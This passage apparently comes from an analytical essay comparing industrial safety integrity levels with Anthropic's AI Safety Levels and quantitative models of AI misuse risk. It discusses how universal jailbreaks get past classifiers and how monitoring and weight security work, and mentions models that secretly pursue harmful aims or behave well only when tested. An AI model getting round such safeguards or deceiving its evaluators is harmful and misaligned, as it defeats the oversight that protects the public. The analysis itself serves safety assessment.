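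After Triton, the FBI advised plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and set an alarm to sound whenever a controller is in the mode that allows reprogramming. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only controllers left in that mode. The mode was useful for maintenance but dangerous if left on afterwards, like the lowered lever on Tank 912.

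### Levels defined by the attacker

IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, also has four levels, but each describes the attacker that a system should withstand rather than a probability of failure. Braband (2016) explains in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* that a system can have a different level for each of seven requirements, which include checking users' identities, protecting the system from changes and keeping data confidential. This makes 4^7, or 16,384, possible combinations. The flexibility is useful because confidentiality often matters little for a safety system, and encrypting all its data could complicate testing and maintenance.

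RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a similar scale for AI developers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model. RAND's five levels also describe attackers:

| Level | IEC 62443: protects against | RAND: likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | Amateurs |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
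| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extended resources, specialist skills and high motivation | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | No such level | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

A step up on these scales means only protection against a stronger attacker, whereas a step up in SIL means a tenfold increase in risk reduction. RAND's "likely" is not a numerical probability that an analyst could use in a risk calculation.

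*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) likewise finds "no simple match" between security levels and SILs. It proposes that every safety-related signalling system meet the level 1 requirements, because accidental misuse is a safety hazard anyway. Railway safety standards already cover more than half of the 41 requirements at that level, and good practice usually covers another quarter. Railway safety cases usually do not address the rest.

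Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended level 2 for several dangerous capabilities and level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. RAND's levels are mainly meant to protect confidentiality, which is often a minor concern for a shutdown system. Someone who steals the weights can run the model outside the developer's monitoring and access controls and retrain it to weaken its refusals. One theft can therefore defeat several safeguards, and the developer has no way to undo it, whereas Petro Rabigh could clean its controllers and restart.

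### Whether anyone can estimate attack frequencies

Cusimano and Gale, who work for the industrial engineering firm aeSolutions, argue that the likelihood of a deliberate act can be estimated. They point out that organisers of the Olympic Games have to assess security risks somehow. They recommend breaking the likelihood into parts. One method, called FAIR, separates how often an attacker tries from how vulnerable the system is. It then divides the frequency of attempts into how often the attacker comes into contact with the system and how probable an attempt is on each contact.

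This helps a team see where it disagrees, but the team still needs a source for each part's figure. Cusimano and Gale concede that there is "no database of frequencies for cyber events" and that their likelihoods mainly rank threats against each other. A team can use a ranking to decide which weakness to fix first, but not to tell whether the vessel's attack frequency is below once in 10,000 years, because every estimate could be a hundred times too low without changing the order.

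Braband thinks that engineers should avoid calculating security risk. A 2015 draft of part of IEC 62443 scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied the scores, and divided by 4 to get a "cyber security risk reduction factor", which determined the security level. A critical event judged unlikely then scores 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a minor event judged certain, and both lead to level 2. But the scores only rank the categories. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no defined meaning. Braband found that in similar schemes, scenarios with equal scores could differ in real risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

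Others still want a combined method. The 2022 paper with the emergency door example combines SILs, IEC 62443 security levels and a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities in one risk calculation. It uses the result to prioritise threats, which is less ambitious than allocating a failure probability.

Thomas (2017), in *"Security Risk" and Probability*, doubts that the vulnerability part of such estimates can ever be small. He knew of no system that had withstood a systematic attack, and advised engineers to assume that vulnerabilities exist unless they have strong proof of security. This may be too pessimistic, since American prosecutors allege that the Triton group also tried and failed to break into a US refinery owner's computers in 2018. But one failed attempt is weak evidence that a plant can resist a determined group for years.

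Operating history is of little use for estimating the rate of rare attacks. If a plant has gone 20 years without one, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.15 a year, which is 1,500 times the vessel's limit. Pooling data from many plants may greatly understate the rate for those most at risk, because attackers choose plants for their owners, their location or their poor defences. If one of 1,000 similar plants suffered such an attack in 20 years, the average would be once in 20,000 plant-years, or half the limit, but the rate at the likeliest targets could be far higher. The average also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and the first successful attack may make the next one easier.

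Estimation is easier to justify where attempts are frequent. A company can count attempts to guess its passwords, and an AI developer can count many of the persistent attempts to misuse its model, so some AI risk models include attempt rates. The success rate is harder to predict from past attempts, because one attacker can find a method that works and share it with thousands of others.

For a plant like the one in the vessel example, it is probably more useful to leave out the attack frequency and ask what would still work if an intruder controlled every programmable device. The vessel would still have its relief valve, which fails once in 100 demands. The company can test that valve, record the results and decide whether reducing the risk by a factor of 100 is enough, without predicting what a foreign intelligence service will do.

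## What Anthropic's AI Safety Levels specify

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, bases its safeguards on what a model can do rather than on how often people will try to misuse it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023, links dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

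### One threshold, two standards

The first threshold to bring a stricter level into force was CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The ASL-3 deployment standard then requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and the ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights from theft by most attackers.

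A model can come under ASL-3 without having reached the threshold, because Anthropic also applies the higher standards when it has not yet determined that a model is far enough below. It did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons, and that the company could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3. Anthropic kept the option of returning the model to ASL-2, the company's baseline, if further tests cleared it.

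### Safeguards around the model

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that someone who wants to build a weapon with the model's help needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Getting them requires a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's restrictions. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, and especially about those that largely preserve the quality of the answers.

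Access controls determine which safeguards apply to each user. Organisations can apply for an exemption if the filters would block their legitimate work. Anthropic's staff check each applicant's legitimacy, security practices and compliance with company policy.

ASL-2 already required training the model to refuse harmful requests. ASL-3 adds real-time classifiers, which are separate language models that read the user's requests and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

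More powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards. This is too late to stop an answer, but it can reveal that a jailbreak is in use. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can retrain the real-time classifiers on machine-generated variations of it. Making a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another hour or two, though deployment can add days. In one test, Anthropic retrained a classifier on the earlier half of about 16,000 prompts from testers who had tried to get past the safeguards. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The retrained classifier also refused more harmless questions, including 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

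Multiplying the failure rates of the trained refusals and the classifiers gives their combined failure rate only if the two fail independently. That is doubtful, because both rely on language models from the same company, and a request that confuses one may well confuse the other. Anthropic lists filters of a different kind among its possible responses to persistent jailbreaks, such as classifiers that read the model's internal state or rules that match fixed patterns of text.

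### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of these filters. For ASL-3, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software.

One unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and an intruder can send out only one megabyte a second without attracting attention, stealing them would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. As with the two-channel signalling computer, the protection depends on quick detection.

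The standard covers criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not state hackers who specifically target the company. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The company argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users with a jailbreak, and that few employees could steal a model.

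### What counted as sufficient evidence

The ASL-3 deployment standard has seven criteria: threat modelling, defence in depth, red-teaming (attacks by testers), rapid remediation, monitoring, rules for trusted users, and equivalent protection when a partner company hosts the model. None sets a failure probability. The red-teaming criterion leaves open how many hours testers should spend and what counts as a pass, because both depend partly on how well monitoring and rapid remediation work. The company therefore has to judge the safeguards together. A plant engineer who credits a relief valve with a risk reduction factor of 100 can calculate how much the shutdown function still has to contribute, but ASL-3 does not assign each safeguard a share of the risk reduction.

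Anthropic considered a numerical target but rejected it because there were no solid real-world statistics on the risk of AI-assisted weapons. Instead, it set out to identify the most likely paths to harm and place "significant obstacles" in them. It explicitly rejected a stricter reading of its own standard that would have required safeguards against every path, or safeguards that always work.

The main evidence came from red-teaming. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. In an earlier exercise, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that got nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

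By the 3/p rule, 3,000 hours without a success would give 95% confidence that such testers succeed less than once in 1,000 hours. The four successes in the public challenge came from people who had each worked about 50 hours. The exercises defined success differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that one group of attackers' success rate may be an unreliable estimate of another's.

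Neither exercise tested the deployed classifiers, which were smaller and had a lower target for false refusals. Anthropic warned that these might be less robust. A developer can reach any block rate by making a classifier refuse more requests, so a block rate means little without the same classifier's false-refusal rate.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It explains that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the world could end up less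 safe.

Anthropic still commits to delaying its models in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate AI research but cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Both commitments depend on what the company knows about its competitors, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either commitment applies.

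The levels are now mainly a name for current protections. Under version 1 of the policy, an ASL described both a model and its safeguards, and from October 2024 it described only the safeguards. Version 3 keeps the ASL-3 protections, but for future capabilities it calls for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of fixed lists of controls, which Anthropic found "overly rigid". For example, if a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, the policy recommends that the industry secure weights at roughly RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for such a model, applied to more uses.

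GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, to admit constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi quotes a harsher judgement from the critic Nathan Calvin, who objects that version 3 abandons the promise to slow or stop when the company cannot show that the risk is under control. Both may be right, because an unconditional limit is useful only if the company would stop at that limit, but without one, outsiders have less to hold the company to.

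The policy leaves Anthropic free to slow down. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has announced a six-week delay to new models. The delay will last until January, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.

### How often the company reassesses

The first version of the policy called for tests of dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that one round finished three days late. The three-month deadline had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so from October 2024 the company tested after six months of accumulated improvements, or sooner if effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency.

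The same revision dropped a fixed safety margin. Tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale, but the available methods could not predict that with confidence.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to publish a Risk Report assessing all its deployed models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Those 30 days start at the determination, so staff may already have been using the model for some time. In the 2025 report, Anthropic promised to fully reassess the ASL-3 deployment safeguards at least once a year, and to act within 30 days of learning of a change that could weaken them.

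Plant engineers calculate a proof test interval from a failure rate and a target PFDavg. Anthropic has neither, so it chooses intervals by what its teams can do well and how fast models change. If a model can cross a threshold at any time and the company tests every six months, it will detect the crossing three months late on average. The policy does not address whether that delay is acceptable, which would depend on how much harm the model could do in those months.

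Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms. The bands that define SILs, however, have stayed the same through several editions of IEC 61508, so engineers can compare a valve assessed in 2005 with one assessed today.

### Risk in words

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on capabilities and safety, with each new model. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it had to address whether the models could automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not, but said ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

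The Risk Reports cover the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's announcement of version 3 said the reports would "quantify risk", but the headings of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rate it in words. They rate unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues harmful aims in all its work, as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

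The report bases "very unlikely" on four weaker findings. Experience with earlier models and the direct assessment of the current ones each support rating such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to cause it and a review of the actual training each support "somewhat unlikely". A conclusion stronger than any of the findings behind it can be sound only if no single error would undermine several of them. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that behaves well only when tested could have distorted both the current assessment and past ones.

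SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one risk grade from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models. The change shows that the company thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much. According to a heading in thezvi's post, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

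### ASLs and SILs compared

| | Safety integrity level | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Tolerable frequency of an accident | What the model can do |
| Existing safeguards | Each gets a stated credit | None gets a separate credit |
| What the level covers | One safety function | All the safeguards around a model |
| Requirement | A failure probability, plus rules for hardware and development | Kinds of safeguard, plus a convincing overall case |
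| Next level up | Ten times the risk reduction | No fixed ratio |
| Reassessment | Interval calculated from failure rate and target | Interval chosen by the company |
| Who writes the rules | An international standards body | The company |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by the University of York safety researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan, nevertheless calls ASLs and similar schemes a "potential analogue" of SILs. The researchers would like industry standards for each hazard these schemes cover, like those that car makers follow for their own version of SILs. They suggest that such standards could clarify which process and measurements a developer uses. They acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

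ASL-3 most closely resembles the part of a SIL that has no number, the lists of development methods that IEC 61508 recommends for software. Both rest on the judgement that more rigour makes failure less likely. A shared standard could specify what testers must try, for how long and with what access, even without agreement on a tolerable frequency. But attaching a rate to ASL-3 without new evidence would invite the objection that Redmill and McDermid raised against SILs for software.

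### Converting a block rate

Suppose a classifier stops 95% of harmful attempts. It fails on 1 in 20, so it seems to have an RRF of 20, which is SIL 1. The block rates that Anthropic published for its ASL-3 classifiers before release can be converted in the same way:

| Test set | Blocked | Apparent RRF | Apparent SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions on weapons-related knowledge | 64.6% | 2.8 | None |
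| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% | 3.6 | None |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% | 59 | 1 |
| Known jailbreaks applied to 25 biology questions | 99.7% | 333 | 2 |
| Prompts from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% | No upper limit | Cannot be determined |

The same classifiers qualify for SIL 2 or for no SIL, depending on the test set. The two lowest rates don't necessarily mean the classifiers failed, because those public tests leave out the most dangerous questions and the classifiers should allow some of the others. The perfect score can't be interpreted without the sample size. If the trial had 300 independent prompts, a perfect score would support a claimed failure rate of at most 1% under the 3/p rule.

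The fourth test had about 10,000 examples, all variations of only 25 questions, and about 30 got past the classifiers. If all 30 concerned one question, the classifiers missed about 7.5% of that question's roughly 400 variations, and the RRF against an attacker who needed that answer would be 13 instead of 333.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt is an independent trial and the classifier stops a proportion b of them, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − b^n:

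| Attempts | 95% blocked | 99% blocked | 99.9% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 5.8% |

A blocked attacker has every reason to try again, so the number of attempts a safeguard faces depends partly on its success. A relief valve that fails once in 100 demands is different because stopping one demand does not cause another.

Monitoring can cut the series short. Suppose reviewers shut an attacker out after a blocked attempt with probability r, and that the attacker cannot return under another name. With a 95% block rate, the probability of getting at least one answer first is:

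0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × r)

This is 34% if r is 0.1 and 10% if r is 0.5. The later review then matters as much as the classifier, even though it doesn't block anything itself.

One answer is also far from enough to build a weapon. If someone needed 24 answers and each attempt had a 5% chance, they would need about 480 attempts on average, most of which would show up in monitoring. A universal jailbreak removes nearly all of that effort because a method that works once keeps working, so attempts are no longer independent. In the extreme case, one attacker in 20 has a method that always works and the other 19 have no working method. The classifier still blocks 95% of attempts, and persistence doesn't help the 19, but the safeguard gives no protection against the remaining attacker. If that person publishes the method, the safeguard gives no protection against anyone until the company repairs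 it.

Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". Treated as a PFDavg, that is 0.1 to 0.2, which at best falls just short of SIL 1. The figure depends on repair time, as it does for railway equipment. A limit of one day in ten allows a new jailbreak every ten days if each works for one day before a fix, but only every 100 days if each works for ten.

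The average also poorly predicts what one attacker can do. An attacker who needs months of help would be cut off on most days, but one who could collect everything in a day would only have to wait for a jailbreak to appear. Anthropic thinks the first case is much more likely, though it admits it is not certain.

The estimate also assumes that the classifiers are running. In 2025 the company said an outage would be worse than a period with a public jailbreak, but it expected outages to be rare. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that the biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and downgraded a verdict from the February report. The classifiers' failure probability for those exchanges was 1, whatever their block rate in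 tests. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added risk may have been small.

### What a valid figure would need

Calculating a failure probability for these safeguards would first require defining a demand, which could be one message, one conversation or one person's whole project. The choice can greatly change the result. With a 95% block rate and 60 independent attempts per project, the safeguard has an RRF of 20 per attempt but fails at least once in 95% of projects. To limit such failures to 5% of projects, it would have to block 99.91% of attempts, an RRF of about 1,170. The safeguard would therefore have to meet a SIL 3 target for each attempt to achieve SIL 1 for the project. To support that block rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,500 representative attempts, all blocked.

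The figure would also need a defined attacker, with a stated level of skill, time, money and access. CBRN-3 concerns people with a basic technical education, while the red-teaming mostly measured people who were good at finding jailbreaks. The two groups overlap once someone publishes a jailbreak, because using it takes less skill than finding it.

Finally, the test set would have to contain the questions and methods such an attacker would use, in realistic proportions. It would also go out of date. Retraining the classifiers restarts the count, as changing any program does, and attackers change their methods even if the classifiers stay the same.

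Automation may make the necessary number of tests feasible. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of matching or exceeding its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. It built an automated red-teaming system and compared the system's results with those from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Such a system can make thousands of attempts on every new classifier, but those attempts are representative only if human attackers would find the same weaknesses.

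## Proposals for numerical targets for AI safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that other AI companies' safety frameworks also tie safeguards to capability thresholds. A developer can follow such a framework without estimating how much harm the safeguards prevent. Several researchers have tried to estimate this.

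### A tolerance and a pair of thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, proposes that a developer first set a risk tolerance, as a plant engineer would. The tolerance is preferably expressed as a probability and a severity per year. If severity is hard to measure, the developer can attach a probability to a described event, such as at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

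The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by counting the conversations each month in which users jailbreak the model. Once the risk indicator passes its limit, the control indicator must reach a stated value. If the safeguards can't achieve that value, the developer stops development until they can.

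*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives an example with fictional figures, using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must reach level 3 on RAND's security scale to keep the yearly chance of damage on the order of $500 million below 1%. According to a footnote, linking capabilities to risks in this way "remains challenging".

Any two of the three quantities determine the third. For the pressure vessel, the unknown was the reliability of the shutdown function. Campos and colleagues expect AI developers to solve instead for the limit on the model's capabilities. Few safeguards work against the most serious risks, so developers mostly have to take the safeguards as given and limit capabilities to match. Similarly, a plant engineer who couldn't get a better valve would have to run the vessel at a lower pressure.

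The control indicator is the part of the framework closest to a SIL target. It expresses the effect of all the safeguards as one number, so a developer can decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it. The developer also divides its tolerance among capabilities, as a "budget". A company that wants a model to be good at coding might allow a larger share for cyber attacks. These shares add up, like those of the ETCS hazard rate. But the framework does not explain how to divide the control indicator among safeguards.

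Control indicators were rare in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates one developer at 6% on them. That developer already scored each risk out of 64 before and after mitigation, but had set no limit for the score after mitigation.

### Who sets the tolerance

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the acceptable level of risk through a democratic process. They use the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model, which accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. When they wrote, no AI developer had stated a comparable figure.

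The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with part of the AI Act, lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, signatories must specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, determine whether a model's risks meet them, and use the result to decide whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria take the form of risk tiers, which must be measurable, based on model capabilities and defined in advance. A company therefore can't relax its criteria just before a launch.

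*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for companies to keep assessing whether their mitigations work. Companies will often have to use mitigations that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A tier based on capabilities is more like an ASL threshold than a tolerable frequency, and two companies can accept different levels of the same risk.

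### From jailbreak tests to yearly harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind aims to write such cases to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low" (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes what one might contain for a hypothetical developer who has to show that expected harm stays below a threshold T.

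The developer first asks experts for a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers then try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets and how long the answers take to get. The testers should own no shares in the company and should be better at getting answers than the attackers of concern, who are novices with less than $30,000.

An "uplift model" converts those times into harm. For each situation, the yearly risk is:

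R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful attempt. The probability that an attempt succeeds after an attacker has spent time t on it is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Experts estimate all four, partly from tests of the model's capabilities.

The safeguards enter through the time they cost an attacker:

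p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Someone who makes Q requests a day to an unguarded model needs r/Q days to get r answers. With safeguards, reaching the same chance of success takes an extra E(r) days, the figure from the testers. To find the added harm, the developer calculates R for the safeguarded model and subtracts R for a world without the model.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt, and each needs 300 answers for a 10% chance of success. At five requests a day, that takes 60 days with an unguarded model, and 40% of the novices would persist that long:

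20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8 successes a year

If evading the safeguards takes half a day per answer, the project grows to 210 days. If 5% of novices would persist that long, there are 0.1 successes a year, and the safeguards have an RRF of 8. If a universal jailbreak instead takes 30 days to find and then works on every request, the project takes 90 days. If a quarter of novices would persist that long, there are 0.5 successes a year, and the RRF is 1.6. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, the RRF drops to 1.

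This method estimates risk from test results better than a block rate does, because it accounts for attackers' persistence and for attack methods that keep working. It also largely avoids multiplying the safeguards' failure rates, because the testers attack the trained refusals and the classifiers together, so a trick that defeats both shows up in the result. A separate team tests how hard it is to get around account bans, and the developer adds the delay that bans would cause.

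The drawback is that the developer learns little about each safeguard's contribution. The developer cannot tell from a result of 210 days whether the classifiers could be weaker if the refusals were stronger. To find out, the developer would have to change one safeguard and test the whole set again.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, though they think all can be made conservative. One assumption is that attempts are independent. If they are not, a yearly average can still be right because expected successes add up regardless, but only if the testers' times reflect the jailbreaks that attackers share. The developer therefore keeps testing after release, and testers may search social media for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets.

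The developer also needs time to respond. In a simulation with example settings, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the yearly risk takes three months to pass the threshold. A developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month stays below it. The developer has this time only because the simulated attackers need months to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harm that takes a few days.

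They also give no value for T and call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

### Models of AI-assisted cyber attack

SaferAI has tried to fill in such parameters for cyber attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state hackers. The general method is the subject of a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model has the same form:

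expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so experts estimate the probability of each step given that the one before it worked. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds, even if the steps are not independent.

The researchers first estimate the risk without AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by groups of about ten criminals, they give these figures:

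| | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Product | 75 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The last row exaggerates the range, since both quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the uncertainty is clearly large even for a familiar crime. The "most likely" figure of ten groups starts from about 700 affiliates of ransomware services. Murray and colleagues assume that about 200 are groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups target companies of this kind. Of the groups that do, 40% both encrypt and steal data, and 29% of those break in through a software vulnerability. Anyone with better data can replace one of these percentages and recalculate.

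The definition of an attempt matters as much as the data. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 a year for each person involved. Murray and colleagues found that implausible, so they counted only attacks on a company that a ransomware group had already selected.

To estimate the effect of AI, they asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then estimated again after a discussion. A computer then drew thousands of random samples from these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

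The human experts estimated only the ransomware model described above. For the other models, the researchers used a language model that played five different experts. On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase calculated from the simulated experts' estimates.

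The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline. This tendency is an artefact of the method. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

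The models also leave out the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI, which is the quantity that matters most for allocation. They assume that attackers have full use of it, because even the most advanced AI models could still be jailbroken. Murray and colleagues suggest adding this probability as a factor. It would equal the reciprocal of the safeguards' combined RRF, so leaving it out gives the safeguards no credit.

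### An invented allocation

The pressure vessel calculation could in principle apply to an AI model, given a risk tolerance, an attempt rate and a factor for access. All figures in the following example are invented.

A developer expects 1,000 serious misuse attempts a year and tolerates one success in ten years. The safeguards must therefore provide a combined RRF of:

1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000

The developer assigns 10 to access controls, 20 to trained refusals and 50 to monitoring that can interrupt a conversation:

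| Safeguard | RRF | Attempts a year that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | 10 | 100 |
| Trained refusals | 20 | 5 |
| Monitoring with interruption | 50 | 0.1 |

None of these figures looks ambitious. An RRF of 50 is only SIL 1, and an RRF of 10 falls just short of it. The allocation also shows trade-offs between safeguards. If users complain about refusals and the developer relaxes the refusals to an RRF of 10, monitoring has to reach an RRF of 100.

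Now suppose that 1% of attempts defeat all three safeguards for a shared reason, such as an attacker taking over the account of an approved research institute. The access controls admit the attacker, the model answers because the user appears to be authorised, and the monitoring ignores requests that are normal for that institute. Ten attempts a year then succeed, which is a hundred times the tolerance.

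The separate figures can all still be correct. Monitoring with an RRF of 50 misses 2% of attempts, and the shared cause accounts for half of those. The result depends almost entirely on how common the shared cause is:

| Attempts that defeat all three for one reason | Successes a year | Combined RRF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | about 900 |
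| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 |

In the last row, raising the RRF of monitoring from 50 to 90 would prevent almost none of the ten successes. Requiring a fresh identity check before an approved account gets answers on dangerous subjects would help more.

Testing the safeguards one at a time would take far fewer attempts than testing them together. By the 3/p rule, showing RRFs of 10, 20 and 50 with 95% confidence takes 30, 60 and 150 attempts, or 240 in total, provided every attempt is blocked. Showing directly that no more than one attempt in 10,000 gets past all three takes 30,000. The developer avoids the other 29,760 tests by assuming that the safeguards fail independently, but has less evidence for this assumption than for any other.

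The developer could instead measure each safeguard only on attempts that got past the previous ones, as Murray and colleagues do for the steps of an attack. The safeguards would then not need to be independent, but collecting 150 attempts that reach the monitoring would still take about 30,000 attempts, because only one in 200 gets that far. Starting testers at the last safeguard would be quicker, but their attempts might be easier to catch than those that had defeated the first two.

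A thousand attempts a year, or almost three a day, is also far above the limit for low-demand mode. If attempts were short, a published jailbreak that defeated all three safeguards at once could work for only about 53 minutes a year without exceeding the yearly tolerance. A brief gap matters much less for projects that take months, and the calculation by Clymer and colleagues suits them better than a failure probability per attempt.

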